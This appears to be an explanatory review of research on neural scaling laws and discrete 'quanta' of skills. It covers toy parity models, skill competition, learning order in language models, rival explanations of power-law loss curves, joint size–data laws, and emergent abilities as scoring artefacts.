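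The response function matters for real networks because ReLU and most other common units have q = 1. When Ben Arous and colleagues simulated ReLU networks, the loss dropped quickly at first, then followed a power law with nearly the exponent of the quadratic theory, and finally changed slope again. With a simpler unit that combines only the first two Hermite polynomials, the measured exponents were −1.08 and −1.38, against predictions of −1 and −1.33. They conjecture that the theory extends to such units.

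Four papers from 2026 reach scaling laws by related routes:

- *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) analyses a two-layer network and derives plateaus, features that emerge one after another, and power laws from a single mechanism.
- Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, treat a deeper target whose features combine into more complicated ones. They prove that each feature has a sharp threshold in the number of samples.
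- *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives power laws in the limit of vanishing starting weights. It points out that step-like learning can produce any decreasing loss curve, so the power law has to come from the data.
- *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) studies a classifier with a growing number of classes whose frequencies follow a power law.

None of these settings resembles text in every respect, and they depart from it in different ways:

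| Work | What the learner has to find | What the proof assumes and language lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | The hidden positions of one parity | Independent, evenly random bits and a single rule |
| Ren and colleagues | Many directions | Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions, the same response with q above 2 for every skill |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Many directions | Gaussian inputs and quadratic responses |
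| *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* | Many directions | An answer that depends on directions whose importance falls as a known power law |
| Wortsman Zurich and colleagues | Features built from other features | A known hierarchy, which a special layer-by-layer algorithm exploits |
| *Neural Quadratic Forms* | Separate features | Power-law correlations, infinite width and vanishing starting weights |
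| *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* | Class boundaries, with no new features | A fixed list of separate classes |

Gaussian inputs describe words poorly, because words are discrete and depend strongly on their neighbours. The two neuron models are more realistic than multitask parity in one respect, though, because every input involves all the target neurons at once, which makes the examples polygenic. The total loss still follows a power law, so the power law does not require each example to use a single skill.

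But the neuron models contain no rare skills. Every example carries information about every neuron, and some neurons are learned late because their contributions are small. By contrast, most examples carry no information about an ability that matters in one document out of a million. The logistic regression model has rare classes, but its learner doesn't have to discover any features. A theorem for the multitask parity problem itself would have to handle both feature discovery and rare skills.

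### Features that form before the loss falls

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in transformers trained on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph problems. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best network at each compute budget stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped quickly with more compute. On addition, for example, the loss barely improved at first, then fell to nearly zero.

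Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks computed the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry in addition, the bit passed from one column to the next. For each feature they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity, and compared it with a probe on an untrained network. Some features were readable well before the loss dropped, both across budgets and within single training runs. They call these quiet features.

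They checked whether the networks use the features by removing each feature's direction from the internal activity. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the queue of waiting vertices in a graph search raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Removing the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition or multiplication, but it raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition.

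Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. A network that gets some of the carries right still makes mistakes, so learning the parts brings little benefit until they work together. Parity is similar, since getting two of three positions right gives no benefit.

The causal evidence is weaker for the plateau than for the finished network. The addition networks in the removal test already had a loss near zero, so the test shows that a trained network relies on the carry, but not that the early carry caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read again at the largest budgets, perhaps because the networks switched to other representations. The probes require researchers to know which intermediate results to look for. Measuring weight movement, as Barak and colleagues did, requires no such knowledge, but it doesn't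 show which ability is forming.

### Do separate time scales make skills independent?

Nam and colleagues speculated that the skills of a real network barely interact, relying on the skills having separate time scales. Ren and colleagues prove that learning can be nearly independent without widely separated time scales. For example, at γ = 0.8, the weights of target neurons 100 and 101 differ by only 0.8%, so their time scales are almost the same.

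Independence comes from three other features of their setting. The learner's weights start so small that its neurons barely affect each other's errors. Once a neuron has matched a target, that target no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other neurons. And in very high dimensions each jump is so brief that small random differences in the starting overlaps are enough to separate neighbouring jumps in time.

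The last condition fails in the multilinear model, where skills far down the list overlap. The overlap is harmless because skills cannot interact in that model, but it could matter in a network that has to discover its skills.

The directions in a quadratic network interact, but in the limit of high dimension this does not change when the network discovers each one. This suggests a weaker version of the claim, that a formula treating skills as independent could predict when each one appears even if the network's actual path is more complicated. The success of the five-skill forecast is consistent with this weaker claim.

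ReLU networks break the independence of skills in a more basic way. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, the loss first dropped when the network learned a single direction combining all the target neurons, rather than any particular skill. Narrow networks are another exception because they sometimes learn a rarer skill in place of a more common one.

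## What changes when skills depend on each other or compete?

In the model of Nam and colleagues, each skill has its own two weights and doesn't affect the others. Real skills are less independent. Solving a word problem takes reading, arithmetic and some planning, and a network learns all of these with the same weights and the same optimiser. How this changes the model's predictions depends on how the skills interact.

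### Abilities that need several skills at once

Suppose a task needs five skills, a network succeeds at each of them 80% of the time, and its failures are independent. It then completes the whole task with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. At 90% per skill the figure is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%. These results depend heavily on the failures being independent. At 80% per skill, the network would solve 80% of the tasks if all five skills always failed on the same examples, and none if their failures never coincided.

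The composite skill also arrives later than its parts. Suppose each part's chance of success follows the same logistic curve, and the odds of success grow by a factor of e in each unit of time. The composite then reaches 50% about 1.9 units after its parts do. It climbs from 5% to 95% in 4.4 units, only about a quarter less than the 5.9 units a single part takes.

If the parts differ in frequency, the composite ability emerges only when the slowest part does. In the five-skill example with α = 0.6, skill 5 takes 13 times as long to emerge as skill 1. By then the other four are nearly complete, so an ability that needs all five follows almost the same curve as skill 5 alone. The calculation does not include how often the combination itself occurs in the training data. A rare ability could therefore emerge early if its parts are common and the network can combine them without training on the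 combination.

Composite examples also break the derivation of the power law by Michaud and colleagues, which needs each example to use one quantum. The damage turns out to be limited. Let q be the share of skill uses that fall on unlearned skills, which is n^(−α)/(αZ) after the network has learned n skills. If every example draws m skills independently from the list and the network needs all of them, the share of examples it still fails is

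1 − (1 − q)^m,

which is close to mq when q is small. The exponent is therefore still α in the long run, but the curve takes a while to get there. With α = 0.4 and m = 5, the loss still to be removed is 86% after 10 skills, 50% after 100 and 23% after 1,000, compared with 32%, 13% and 5% for single-skill examples. Between 100 and 1,000 skills the slope is 0.33, so anyone who read α off this curve would get too low a value.

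Arora and Goyal reached a related conclusion in 2023 using a different theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarises their finding that competence at combinations of skills grows at the same rate as competence at the individual skills.

### Skills that must come first

*Physics of Skill Learning* reports a small experiment on prerequisites. A network with 50 hidden units takes 32-bit strings as input and learns three equally frequent tasks, which are to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The four-bit parity is the parity of the other two answers, so a network that can compute those needs only one more step. The network started to learn the four-bit task just after it had mastered the two-bit tasks.

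That could mean that four-bit parities are harder. The researchers therefore replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the others, and the network learned it much later. So the earlier tasks help with the later one. It is less clear whether the network combines the two answers, because hidden units that already respond to bits 1 to 4 would also speed up learning.

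A rare prerequisite can greatly delay the skill that depends on it. If skill 1 in the five-skill example could start growing only once skill 5 was 95% complete, it would take more than twenty times as long to emerge, and 59% of the data would keep its full loss until then.

It is unclear how often this can happen. An example that needs two skills uses both, so by the definition of Michaud and colleagues, a prerequisite is at least as frequent as any skill that depends on it. But such an example may not teach the prerequisite. In an all-or-nothing task such as parity, having only half of what the task needs does not reduce the loss, so the network has to learn the prerequisite from examples where it helps on its own, and those may be rare.

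Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, works out what a broken order does to the scaling law. Say the network has learned N skills, and J of them form an unbroken run from the top of the list. With skills 1, 2, 4 and 6, J is 2. The remaining loss is at least the frequency of the first missing skill and at most the combined frequency of everything past rank J. (Wang's list consists of components of a target function, whose squared sizes play the part of the frequencies.) If J grows as N^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the loss exponent lies between

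ρα and the smaller of α and ρ(α+1).

For α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40, while a network that learns in strict order gets 0.6. Wang proves that every value in the range is possible. A loss curve can be much flatter than one would expect from the skill frequencies, just because the network skipped some common skills.

### Competition through the optimiser

Skills that have nothing in common can still interfere with each other. The simplest simulation in *Physics of Skill Learning* has 1,000 parameters, and each skill's level is the distance the parameters have moved along that skill's direction. The directions are perpendicular, so plain gradient descent trains each skill without interference from the others.

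Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so when two skills pull a parameter in opposite directions, it moves in the direction of the stronger pull. When the skills have frequencies of 95% and 5%, the rare skill has the stronger pull on only about 3% of the parameters, by a rough calculation. The rare skill therefore makes little progress until the common skill is nearly learned and its gradient has faded. The researchers call this the Domino effect. However rare they made the rarer skill, sign descent took only about twice as long to learn it as to learn the common one.

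They condense the competition into one equation per skill, the Resource model. If u_k is the part of skill k that is still missing, then

du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0).

The sum in the denominator is the skills' total demand on the optimiser, and N_0 is a fitted constant for effort lost to noise. Dividing by p_k u_k leaves the same right-hand side for every skill, so u_k^(1/p_k) is equal for all skills at any moment. The same holds in the one-weight model, where u_k = e^(−ηp_kT). The two models therefore pass through the same states, and competition changes only the speed. As the common skills are learned, the denominator shrinks and the remaining skills are learned faster.

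If N_0 is zero, adding the equations for all skills makes the sums cancel, and the total skill level rises at a constant rate. Learning n skills then takes a time proportional to n instead of n^(α+1), and the loss falls as T^(−α), the same exponent as for model size. For α = 0.4, a skill's learning time should be proportional to p_k^(−0.71). Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.81 with Adam, which is between −0.71 and the −1 that independent skills would give.

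A positive N_0 limits the speed-up. Once the remaining demand falls well below N_0, learning times are again proportional to 1/p_k, so the rarest skills gain least from the end of competition. In the simulations, N_0 rose with noisier gradients, smaller batches and larger learning rates. It did not depend on the number of tasks or their frequencies, which is desirable in a fitted constant. The equation did less well on the unrelated four-bit parity task. To match its learning curve, the researchers had to raise the task's frequency by hand partway through training.

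### Competition for room

When there are more skills than parameters, the skills' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Skills with partly aligned directions help each other, and those with partly opposed directions harm each other. In simulations of up to 100 skills in 10 dimensions, some skills never improved, some became worse than random guessing, and some went up and down during training. None of this can happen in the multilinear model, where a skill's strength only grows towards its final value.

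When the same simulation was run with 1,000 skills, with the kth most common skill's frequency proportional to 1/k, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters with an exponent of about 0.34. The quanta argument predicts an exponent of 0. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models had also found about 0.34, but the match may well be a coincidence, since it is a single number from a toy model with a fixed list of skills.

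Ildiz, Zhao and Oymak (2024) solve a linear version of the problem exactly in *Understanding Inverse Scaling and Emergence in Multitask Representation Learning*. Their learner compresses d inputs into R numbers, where R represents model size, and each task then fits its own linear predictor to those numbers. The tasks come in several families, and the learner chooses the compression that minimizes average error across all of them.

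When each task has unlimited data, the best compression keeps the R directions that matter most on average. In one example with 120 inputs, family 1 depends on the first 60, family 2 somewhat less strongly on the next 30, and family 3 least strongly on the last 30. As R grows, the learner uses its first 60 dimensions for family 1 and the next 30 for family 2. The error on family 3 stays constant until R reaches 90, then falls to zero by 120. The average error falls over this whole range of R.

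They also prove a converse. For any choice of gains for each family at each added dimension, some set of tasks produces exactly those gains, as long as no gain is negative and the weighted average gain never increases with R. The average curve therefore restricts the curve of any one task very little.

With few examples per task, performance on a family of tasks can get worse as the model grows. With so few examples, many predictors fit a task's examples perfectly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, which puts some weight on dimensions the task does not need. A dimension added for family 2 can therefore raise the error on family 1, even though the average error still falls. Ildiz and colleagues trained small linear models with a standard method for learning from few examples, and the errors closely matched their formulas.

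They offer this as a possible explanation of inverse scaling, in which larger language models do worse at a task. *Inverse Scaling* documents the effect on 11 datasets from a public contest but gives different explanations, such as models tending to repeat memorised text rather than follow the instructions in the prompt. Nobody has shown that competition for room causes inverse scaling in a language model.

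### In what order do language models learn?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracks the order in which ten language models learn tasks, using snapshots that the models' developers released from training. The models come from four families and have 410 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 snapshots each from up to the first trillion tokens of training. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They say a task emerges at the first snapshot where accuracy passes a fixed threshold, which is 80% in the main analysis.

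Skills appeared in a similar order across models. Copying came first, then simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs, with a minimum of 0.64.

This agreement depends on the definition of when a task is learned. When the researchers set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best accuracy on the task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was 0.08. They argue that the relative threshold is at fault, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but a fixed threshold is also biased. It places a task late if its test is hard to score well on, no matter when the skill formed. The researchers also put all tasks that a model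 never learned into one group at the end, which raises the agreement between models that fail at the same hard tasks.

If a composite skill needed its parts, it could not emerge before them. The composite emerged no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. All three of those last cases involved the task of naming a first letter.

The researchers also predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. When they used only simple tasks as predictors, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 0.135. This suggests that composite tasks share something their parts lack, perhaps the difficulty of learning to chain steps, which a plain product of skills leaves out.

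Wang reanalysed the curves that the project had released for four models, to test whether models agree more about the order of a composite and its own part than about the order of unlinked pairs. They seemed to in a first comparison, but its unlinked pairs consisted of two simple tasks, which are generally harder to order than a simple task and a composite. Wang therefore held each composite fixed and compared its own parts with unrelated simple tasks. The table gives the difference in the share of model pairs that agree, linked minus unlinked, under two measures that use no threshold.

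| Comparison | Area under the accuracy curve | Time of steepest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Against pairs of unrelated simple tasks | +0.128 | +0.278 |
| Same composite, unrelated simple task | +0.029 | −0.068 |
| The same, without six redundant composites | +0.040 | −0.124 |

The redundant composites include a step that does nothing. For example, forming a plural and then converting it to lower case is the same task as forming the plural if the plural is already in lower case. Such cases made up 14 of the 46 prerequisite links.

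Some apparent violations of the order also come from the tests. In one snapshot, a model got 81% on writing the first letter in upper case but 7% on writing the plain first letter, which can't have been the harder task for it. Wang traces cases like this to stricter answer formats in the simple tests. Parts came no later than composites in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the threshold measures, they came strictly earlier in 25% to 28%.

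Wang describes the results, which come from only four models, as diagnostic. The results weaken the claim that prerequisites determine the order in which skills are learned more than the claim that models share an order. Under the area measure, models agreed on 78% to 91% of orderings, depending on the kind of pair, and agreement was only slightly higher for linked pairs than for the rest.

### Do benchmark scores move together?

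Independence can also describe how skills vary across many trained models, rather than how one model learns them during training. Researchers can tabulate the scores of many models on many tests and check whether models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence, looks for a few hidden scores per model whose weighted sums best reproduce the table.

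*What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarises several such studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2025, Maimon and colleagues extended the approach to 60 models and 44 tasks and identified eight core skills, and Polo and colleagues built scaling laws in which a few hidden skills drive the scores on many benchmarks.

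These results are consistent with many separate skills, and they don't show how many there are. The solvable models predict strong correlations between test scores when models differ only in size and learn the same long list of independent skills in the same order. A larger model then has every skill a smaller one has and more, so scores on all tests rise together, even though learning one skill does nothing for another. Benchmarks strengthen the effect because each one averages over many skills.

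The number of factors is also an unreliable guide. In the same imaginary collection, suppose 80% of the models are large enough for an easy skill and 20% for a hard one. The correlation between having the two skills is only 0.25, although size alone determines both. The correlation between the hard skill and a slightly easier one, which 25% of the models have, is 0.87. Factor analysis could sort such data into an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor even though size is the only dimension.

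Correlations between skills would be better evidence of dependence if the models had the same size and training budget but different data, because a shared rise with scale could not produce them. Changing one skill and observing another is better still, as in the parity experiment, which replaced the third task with an unrelated one.

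## Does a smooth loss curve show that discrete skills lie beneath it?

A smooth loss curve does not show that discrete skills lie beneath it. Discrete skills with power-law frequencies produce a power-law loss, but so do several processes in which a network learns nothing discrete. For example, the one-weight model follows the same scaling laws as the model with S-shaped learning curves, even though its skills improve gradually from the first step. Other explanations of power-law loss do not involve skills at all.

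### Other routes to a power law

A smooth loss curve can arise without discrete skills. When the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters, it splits into independent parts, one for each of a set of directions in parameter space. Gradient descent shrinks each part exponentially at its own rate, with no plateau. At time t, the parts with rates well above 1/t have nearly vanished, and those with rates well below 1/t have barely shrunk. If the parts with rates below λ make up a share of the starting loss proportional to λ^s for small λ, the loss remaining at large t is proportional to t^(−s). The set of rates, called the spectrum, can be continuous, and a direction need not correspond to anything a person would call an ability.

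Michaud and colleagues credit Sharma and Kaplan with an explanation of how loss falls with model size, based on the dimension of the data. Suppose the correct output is a smooth function of d numbers, and a network with N parameters approximates it by dividing the space into about N patches and fitting a linear function on each. Each patch is about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a linear fit grows as the square of the width, so the squared error grows as the fourth power of the width, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Here d counts the independent ways the data actually vary, which can be far fewer than the number of inputs. The exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia language models would correspond to about 48 dimensions.

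Training may need noise to cross barriers of random height between one solution and a better one. The typical wait at a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If the heights follow an exponential distribution with mean h, in units set by the noise, the share of barriers that take longer than t to cross is proportional to t^(−1/h). If each crossing also lowers the loss by a similar amount, the loss falls as a power law. Physicists use this kind of argument to explain slow relaxation in glasses. The steps are still sudden, but the barrier heights set their timing, and the data need not contain any power law.

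A language model represents far more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small "student" network to reproduce the output of a fixed "teacher". Feature k of the 1,024 input features is active with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the teacher multiplies it by k^(−c).

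If the student has one dimension per feature, each feature approaches its target exponentially and the loss falls with exponent (α+2c)/(α+1). Simulations matched this formula closely. When c = 0, the exponent is α/(α+1). An exponent of 0.5 could come from α = 1 with c = 0 or from α = 0.6 with c = 0.1, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

In a second version, a fixed random matrix compresses the features into 512 dimensions or fewer, and a ReLU with a trained offset then suppresses some of the interference between them. In the middle of training, the exponent was about 1 whatever the values of α and c, whereas the formula without superposition gives 0.09 for α = 0.1 and c = 0. Chen and colleagues also plotted the loss on each feature. The student learned the features one after another without superposition, but improved on all of them at once with it.

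They observed the exponent of 1 but did not derive it. Their analysis of a linear version explains why learning becomes faster and more uniform, but the value 1 appears only with the ReLU and the offset. The result also applies only to the middle of training, since the number of dimensions eventually limits the loss. Real networks learn how to arrange their features, whereas this student had to use a random arrangement.

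### Why the curve cannot identify its cause

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* argues that this ambiguity is general, describing three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape: a heavy tail of rare situations, a power-law spectrum, and differences between learners. The last applies to averages over a population. If each learner's error falls exponentially with time t, and the rates follow a gamma distribution (a common distribution over positive numbers), the average error is exactly a power law in 1 + bt, for some constant b.

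The paper's model can also produce a power law when all situations are equally common. Suppose the chance of mastering a new situation falls as the unmastered share x shrinks, in proportion to x^a. Then dx/dt is proportional to −x^(1+a), and x eventually falls as t^(−1/a).

All these mechanisms can be set to give the same exponent, for example one half:

| Mechanism | Setting that gives an exponent of 1/2 | Resource |
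|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | Frequencies proportional to k^(−2) | Examples or steps |
| Smooth spectrum | Directions slower than λ hold a share of the loss proportional to λ^(1/2) | Steps |
| Data dimension | d = 8 | Parameters |
| Random barriers | Mean height of 2 | Steps |
| Mixture of learners | Gamma distribution with shape 1/2 | Steps |
| Slowing learner | a = 2 | Steps |

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* concludes that a learning curve does not reveal the structure of the learning system, and calls attempts to infer that structure from the curve "methodologically incorrect". The argument is mathematical, and the paper reports no experiments with trained networks.

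The conclusion also weakens the paper's main thesis that the shape of the curve mainly reflects how often the learner meets each situation. If a learner that slows down produces a power law even when all situations are equally common, the curve cannot establish how common each situation is either.

But researchers usually know more than the shape of one curve. If they know the curve comes from a single network, for instance, they can rule out a mixture of learners as the explanation. They can also compare the exponents for several resources, since the explanations don't all relate those exponents in the same way.

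### Comparing the exponents

The quanta account predicts that the exponent for data is α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1), where α_N is the exponent for parameters. Other models of scaling predict α_D = α_N. The two predictions are hard to separate when the exponents are small. For α_N = 0.083, the quanta account gives 0.077, a difference that noise would easily hide. The gap widens at larger exponents, where the quanta account gives 0.25 for α_N = 0.34 and 0.5 for α_N = 1.

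Michaud and colleagues plotted pairs of data and parameter exponents from a database of earlier studies, which covered language modelling, machine translation and speech, among other tasks. Most of the points from one study, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, have a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the quanta account predicts. The exponents from DeepMind's Chinchilla study are slightly closer to the quanta prediction than to being equal. Michaud and colleagues noted that the results are messy, and the "data" exponent in some studies may also really describe training steps, which makes them messier.

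Their own measurements on the Pythia models don't fit the relation well. It predicts that loss falls with training steps with an exponent of 0.077, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06.

Such a failure would not refute discrete skills. In the multitask parity experiment, where the data were built from discrete skills, the exponent for steps was about 0.45. For that value, the relation requires a parameter exponent of 0.82, about twice what the task frequencies imply. Optimisers and early stopping can evidently change the exponents enough to hide the relation.

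A success would not establish discrete skills either. Suppose that a learner with N parameters has an unavoidable error proportional to N^(−α_N), and that noise in D examples adds an error proportional to N/D, as in ordinary statistical estimation. The best choice of N is proportional to D^(1/(α_N+1)), and the total error then falls as D^(−α_N/(α_N+1)). This is exactly the quanta relation, derived without assuming discrete skills. It also holds for the dimension account when the data are noisy. With α_N = 4/d, the data exponent becomes 4/(4+d), the standard statistical rate for a function of that smoothness.

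The comparison can therefore count against models that predict equal exponents, but it cannot single out quanta from the models that remain.

### A joint law for size and data

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* offers a more demanding test, because one formula has to fit many combinations of model size and data. The paper considers developers who have plenty of computing power but a limited supply of text, so their models read the same text many times. Let N be the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The Chinchilla study used a formula that adds a separate term for each resource:

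L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of either resource can remove. In this formula, the benefit of going from 100 million to 400 million tokens is the same for a small model as for a large one. The alternative starts with the number of skills n that a model can learn, which both resources limit together:

L = E + n^(−α), with 1/n = A/N + B/U^(1/(α+1)).

With unlimited data n is proportional to N, and with unlimited size it is proportional to U^(1/(α+1)), as in the quanta account. The paper calls this the Quanta law. A second version, SoftQ, adds a constant ρ that controls how sharply the limit switches from one resource to the other:

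1/n = (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(α+1)))^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1 this is the Quanta law again.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million distinct tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes over the text, learning rate and weight decay, which discourages large parameter values and so limits memorisation. They fitted each formula by minimising the errors in the logarithm of the loss, using a penalty that gives outliers less weight.

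They also fitted a law by Muennighoff and colleagues, which changes the Chinchilla formula so that repeated text and excess parameters count for less and less. In a second test, they fitted every formula without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs. In a third, they fitted the formulas to published results from Kim and colleagues. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the loss. For comparison, the loss itself fell from about 3.6 to 3.3 between the smallest and largest models trained on 100 million tokens.

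| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Unseen 400-million-token runs | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and still beats both older formulas in every test. It does better because the benefit of more text grew with model size in the data, and the Chinchilla formula cannot reproduce this.

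The fitted constants are much less convincing than the errors. If α describes how often skills occur in text and E is the loss of a perfect predictor, similar text should give similar values. Both sets of runs used web text from the same collection, but the SoftQ fits gave:

| Data used for the SoftQ fit | α | E | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 runs | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| The 15 runs with at most 300 million tokens | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
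| Kim and colleagues' runs | 0.59 | 2.44 | 1.45 |

An E of zero means that a perfect model could predict every token of web text with certainty, which is impossible. Yet this fit predicted the 400-million-token runs with a root-mean-square error of only 0.006. Over a limited range, a small exponent with a low floor gives nearly the same curve as a larger exponent with a high floor, and the 20 runs cover only a 20-fold range in size and a 4-fold range in data. The formula can therefore predict the loss well without measuring anything about skills.

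The fit does not test the relation between the exponents, because both new formulas assume it. The Chinchilla formula leaves the two exponents free. Fitted to the 20 runs, it gave 0.52 for size and 0.29 for data, where the relation predicts 0.34 for data. Fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs, it gave 1.16 and 0.46, where the relation predicts 0.54 for data. In both cases the size exponent is larger than the data exponent, as expected, but these estimates come from the formula that fitted worst.

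### What a good fit is worth

A good fit supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would fit worse. By this standard, the power-law shape is almost no evidence for discrete skills. The joint law's success is stronger evidence, because it counts against treating size and data as separate contributions to the loss. But n is a continuous quantity in the formula, so it could equally be the number of directions that a network has learned in a smooth spectrum. The paper does not test that interpretation against discrete skills.

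Whether discrete skills lie beneath a smooth loss curve matters little for predicting total loss but a great deal for predicting a particular ability, because the spectrum and dimension accounts include no moment at which an ability appears. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than one in which most predictions depend on many discrete quanta.

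It is more informative to plot the loss on each feature, as Chen and colleagues did, than to plot only the total. Discrete skills should produce separate drops. A smooth spectrum should produce gradual declines that start immediately, and superposition should produce declines that run in parallel. Researchers could also make one skill more common in the training data. If frequency determines the timing, the network should learn that skill earlier. If random barriers determine it, the change should have little effect, and when the network learns the skill should vary widely between runs that differ only in their random batches. Barak and colleagues found little such variation for single parities.

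## Does a language model's loss fall in steps when it is taken apart?

The loss falls in steps on some tokens, but on most it falls gradually as the model grows. Michaud and colleagues found this by plotting pieces of the loss separately, as they had done for parity. Nobody can sort text by skill in advance, so they used single tokens, the smallest pieces available.

### One curve per token

Michaud and colleagues studied models of the Pythia family with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into vectors. The models had all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same text collection. They ran each model on about 10 million tokens of unseen text from that collection and recorded its loss on each token, which gives every token its own curve of loss against model size.

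The mean of these curves has the exponent of 0.083 reported earlier, but the individual losses vary widely. By far the most common loss is close to zero, and larger models have more tokens with near-zero loss. These tokens add little to the mean, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000.

In the simplest version of the quanta model, each token needs one quantum and every quantum lowers the loss from b to a. Each token's loss is then either a or b, so a histogram of the losses should have two peaks. Multitask parity comes close to this, with losses near 1 bit on unlearned tasks and near 0 on learned ones. The Pythia histograms do not have two peaks. This counts against only the simplest version, because the loss before learning may differ between quanta and some tokens stay partly unpredictable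 however much the model has learned.

The loss curves of single tokens also vary. Michaud and colleagues inspected many and found that on some tokens the loss drops at one model size, but more typically it improves at several. They interpret the first kind of token as monogenic and the second as polygenic, with quanta learned at different sizes each lowering the loss a little.

Minniti and colleagues show what a polygenic curve looks like when the quanta are known. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a parity of its own with a parity shared between tasks. If the task's own parity has one value, that determines the answer. If it has the other value, the answer depends on the shared parity. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can therefore determine the answer half the time and must guess otherwise, which gives an average loss of half a bit. In the task they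 highlight, the loss fell to almost exactly half a bit, stayed there for a while, and dropped to zero when the network learned the shared parity.

The steps are easy to see with only two quanta, but they would blur with many, and the Pythia models are too widely spaced in size to show them. The largest of the seven models is about 340 times the size of the smallest, and each model is on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before it. A token that depended on five quanta spread evenly over this range would improve between almost every pair of neighbouring models, just like a token that improves continuously.

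Any gradual curve can therefore count as polygenic, which makes the label hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also write that the distinction between monogenic and polygenic assumes discrete quanta, and that scaling might change everything a network learns instead of adding pieces to it.

The abrupt curves are not firm evidence either, because each Pythia model in the study is a single training run, and a token's loss may be low in one run and high in another by luck. If one token in 100,000 showed a steep drop by chance, 10 million tokens would contain 100 such cases. Michaud and colleagues say that several runs per model size, differing only in random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices), would be a better test.

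### Jumps made by the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict an emergent ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported cases come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table shows what happens as p rises from 70% to 95%.

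| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (bits) | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.51 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 75% | 0.42 | 2.5 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 85% | 0.23 | 1.5 | 19.7% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount in every row. The share of fully correct answers rises by 2.8 points in the first step and 25 points in the last. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. At 50% accuracy per token, a model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

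The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3's three-digit addition. If the answers were three tokens long, the reported accuracies of under 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to under 22%, 43% and 93% per token, a large but much less sudden improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers.

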